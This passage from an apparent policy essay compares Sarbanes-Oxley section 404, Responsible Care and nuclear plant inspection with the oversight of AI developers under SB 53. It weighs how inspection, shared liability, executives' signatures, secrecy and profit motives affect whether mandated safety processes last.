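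Disclosing a weakness also had financial consequences. Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2009) found that audited changes in the quality of a company's controls shifted its cost of equity, the return that shareholders require, by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. For a company with $1 billion of equity, one percentage point is worth $10 million a year. A finance chief who would otherwise see controls as a nuisance can use that figure to make the case for them to the board.

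In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) examined companies that had to correct their accounts because of faulty controls. Only a minority had disclosed the faults while the accounts were still wrong, and the share fell over time. Auditors at the other companies had missed or accepted the problem. Sarbanes-Oxley gave auditors detailed standards and created a public board to inspect their work, so an AI audit law without comparable supervision would probably have a worse record.

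Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009) also found signs that some small companies invested less and paid out more cash to stay below the $75 million threshold. This finding and the Massachusetts pollution records suggest that an AI developer near a threshold for computing power or revenue might act to stay below it.

For large companies, section 404 has lasted more than 20 years, through several changes of president and a financial crisis. But in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the outside audit, and in 2012 it exempted many newly listed ones for up to five years. Compliance cost these firms the most relative to their size, while large companies had by then built the process into their yearly accounts.

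### Inspection, signatures and shared losses

The cases differ in which pressures backed up the required process.

| Case | Outside inspection | Shared losses | Executive's signature | Insurers or investors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State pollution-planning laws | Varied by state | None | In some states | No strong link | Releases fell by about 30% more; effect faded after six years |
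| Responsible Care, to 1996 | None required | Reputation | Yes | No strong link | Members improved no faster |
| Nuclear operators | About every two years | Reputation and liability | Less important than peers' ratings | Premiums reflect ratings | Large safety gains, with several possible causes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 | Yearly audit at larger firms | None | Yes, with possible criminal penalties | Shareholders react to disclosed weaknesses | More conservative accounts, high costs, many unreported weaknesses |

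The evidence is strongest for repeated inspection. The firms that kept up the process longest were inspected repeatedly, and Short and Toffel found that, among plants under the same law, those inspected repeatedly were more likely to keep their promises. Inspectors also need to see the work itself. INPO's teams watch operators and financial auditors test real payments, whereas the chemical association mostly read its members' descriptions of themselves.

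Personal certification by executives is weaker than it sounds. Chief executives signed the Responsible Care reports, and it made no visible difference. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years, which should make executives careful. But the certification rules began for all listed companies at about the same time as many other reforms, so their effect is hard to isolate. When the SEC made executives at more than 900 large companies swear to their accounts in 2002, Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues (2007) found that the stock market hardly reacted. A signature probably helps most when an executive who wants to sign honestly must first ask subordinates for evidence. SB 53 does not require a signature from any named executive.

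Shared liability is plausible but largely untested. Suppose five AI developers each had to pay $2 billion if any of them caused a disaster. The developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, would then care whether its rivals had finished their tests, and would want someone to check. Without an inspector, it would share a loss it couldn't prevent. A careless developer would also pay only a fifth of the bill, which could make it more careless. Nuclear operators combined shared liability with inspection and with premiums based partly on each plant's own record.

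The evidence for financial pressure is somewhat better, at least where outsiders trust the disclosures. Investors could react to a material weakness because an auditor had confirmed it, but they have much less reliable evidence when a developer reports that its own evaluations went well.

### Eight differences between firms and agencies

Agencies and firms both make decisions separately from their plans, so knowing which type an organization is does little to predict whether it will follow its plans. The differences below should affect how long a mandate lasts, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

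| Difference | Federal agencies | Ordinary firms | AI developers | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cancel the mandate | President for orders, Congress for statutes | Board for company rules, legislature for laws | As for firms, but they also write the text that the law enforces | Good |
| Source of money | Yearly votes in Congress | Sales, lenders and shareholders | Sales, and investors willing to fund very large bets | Some |
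| Competition | Little | Varies by industry | Intense, among a few companies | Some, but mixed |
| Turnover of leaders | Many leave with each administration | Irregular | Founders still lead several | Some |
| Clarity of goals | Several, often in dispute | Profit is clear; safety is less so | Profit and a broad public mission | Plausible only |
| Secrecy | Public records and outside auditors, with exceptions | Accounts are public; safety records often aren't | Trade secrets, plus material that could help attackers | Plausible; strongest where inspectors get in |
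| Sanctions | Fines are rare | Fines, lawsuits and sometimes prison | As for firms, but low maximum fines under US state AI laws | Good |
| Relocation | Not possible | Can move a plant or leave the stock market | Can move staff and computers, but not customers | Mixed |

The evidence is clearest on how mandates are cancelled. An instruction issued as a notice ended PPBS, whereas only Congress could change section 404 and the agencies' performance law, and both survived. AI developers differ from both agencies and listed companies because they can rewrite the frameworks that SB 53 enforces, while a listed company can't rewrite accounting standards to match a competitor's looser ones.

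Leadership turnover threatens these frameworks in both agencies and firms. A new administration replaces an agency's political leaders, often with people who campaigned against their predecessors' ideas. Companies change leaders less predictably. The best long-run evidence from firms is *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which revisited Indian weaving plants nine years after consultants had introduced better management practices in a randomised trial. The plants had dropped about half of the practices, even though the practices had raised productivity. Manager turnover and directors' lack of time were among the most common reasons given. No regulator had required the practices, so the study shows what can happen to useful routines that depend on the people who introduced them.

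Founders' long tenure makes AI developers look more stable than agencies, but many of their safety processes have never been tested by a change of leadership. A framework that works because the founder asks about it depends on that founder's continued interest, a weakness it shares with Truman's management reviews.

Agencies depend on Congress for money, and Congress can fund a planning staff one year and neglect it the next. Firms can pay for safety from sales, but debt may reduce what they spend on it. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that workers' injury rates rose with a company's borrowing. AI developers rely more than most firms on investors who expect rapid growth, so delaying a model out of caution could reduce the money available for the next one. This seems plausible, but injury rates are only indirect evidence for it.

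Competition can corrupt inspectors as well as managers. In New York, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett and colleagues, 2013) found that garages with more local competitors passed more cars, apparently because a strict garage loses business. An AI developer that chooses its own auditor is in much the same position as the driver. But the study covers competition among inspectors, so it doesn't prove that competition among developers makes their safety work worse.

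*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) is the best direct comparison of sanctions on public and private bodies under the same laws. It covers power plants, hospitals and water utilities subject to federal air and drinking-water rules. Publicly owned facilities broke the rules more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalized. Regulators may find it pointless or politically awkward to fine another part of government. AI developers should therefore be easier to discipline than agencies, but a maximum penalty of $1 million removes much of that advantage.

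The effect of secrecy is harder to judge. Reporters could compare what NASA told them about its AI with NASA's own inventory, but they have no such record for most developers. Yet INPO keeps its ratings private, and its inspections still seem to have worked. Access for an independent inspector may matter more than access for the public. Some AI test results could help an attacker, so confidential inspection may be more realistic for developers than full publication.

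The usual argument is that companies have clearer goals than agencies, because a company can measure its success in money while an agency must satisfy people who want different things. Section 404 benefited from this because shareholders also want accurate accounts. But a company can't work out from its financial goal how much to spend on safety, and several AI developers also claim a public mission that is as hard to measure as any agency's. Nobody seems to have shown that clearer goals make a safety process last longer.

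Firms can sometimes escape a rule by leaving. In *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (2008), Christian Leuz, Alexander Triantis and Tracy Wang attributed a jump in companies giving up their SEC registration largely to Sarbanes-Oxley. Some were in financial trouble, and others seemed to want less scrutiny. An AI company couldn't escape California's rules by moving its offices to Texas, because state AI laws apply to models that people in the state can use. It would have to give up its Californian customers. Moving training abroad is possible in theory, but it is much harder than threatening to, because chips, power and staff would have to move too.

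### Does profit make firms better or worse at this?

Nuclear power is an unusually good test of whether the profit motive makes firms less safe, because different kinds of owner run similar reactors. Around 2000, about half of US reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Some officials feared that the new owners would cut corners. Catherine Hausman (2014) found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* that several measures of safety improved after the sales, even as the plants produced more electricity. The profit motive may have helped, because an unsafe reactor earns nothing while it is shut down for repairs. The NRC and INPO, which by then had 20 years of experience, also continued to oversee the reactors.

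The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, had no shareholders, yet it shut down all five of its working reactors in 1985 because of safety problems. Konisky and Teodoro's results are consistent with this.

Profit does not make firms reliable either. The Indian weaving plants abandoned practices that made them money, which a firm can do through inattention. The dirtier chemical companies joined Responsible Care without improving faster than the rest. A firm can keep such a label because it is useful, even when it is unprofitable.

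Later work on Responsible Care suggests that who bears the harm is a better predictor of what firms will do. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found in one study that the programme raised members' toxic pollution by about 16%, and in another that it cut their plants' industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds, even though the same companies were following the same codes. One likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, while most of the harm from ordinary emissions falls on the neighbours.

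For an AI developer, theft of its model weights is like the explosion, and a customer's misuse of the model is like the emissions. Inspectors with limited time should therefore spend more of it on safeguards against misuse, even at a company with an excellent security record.
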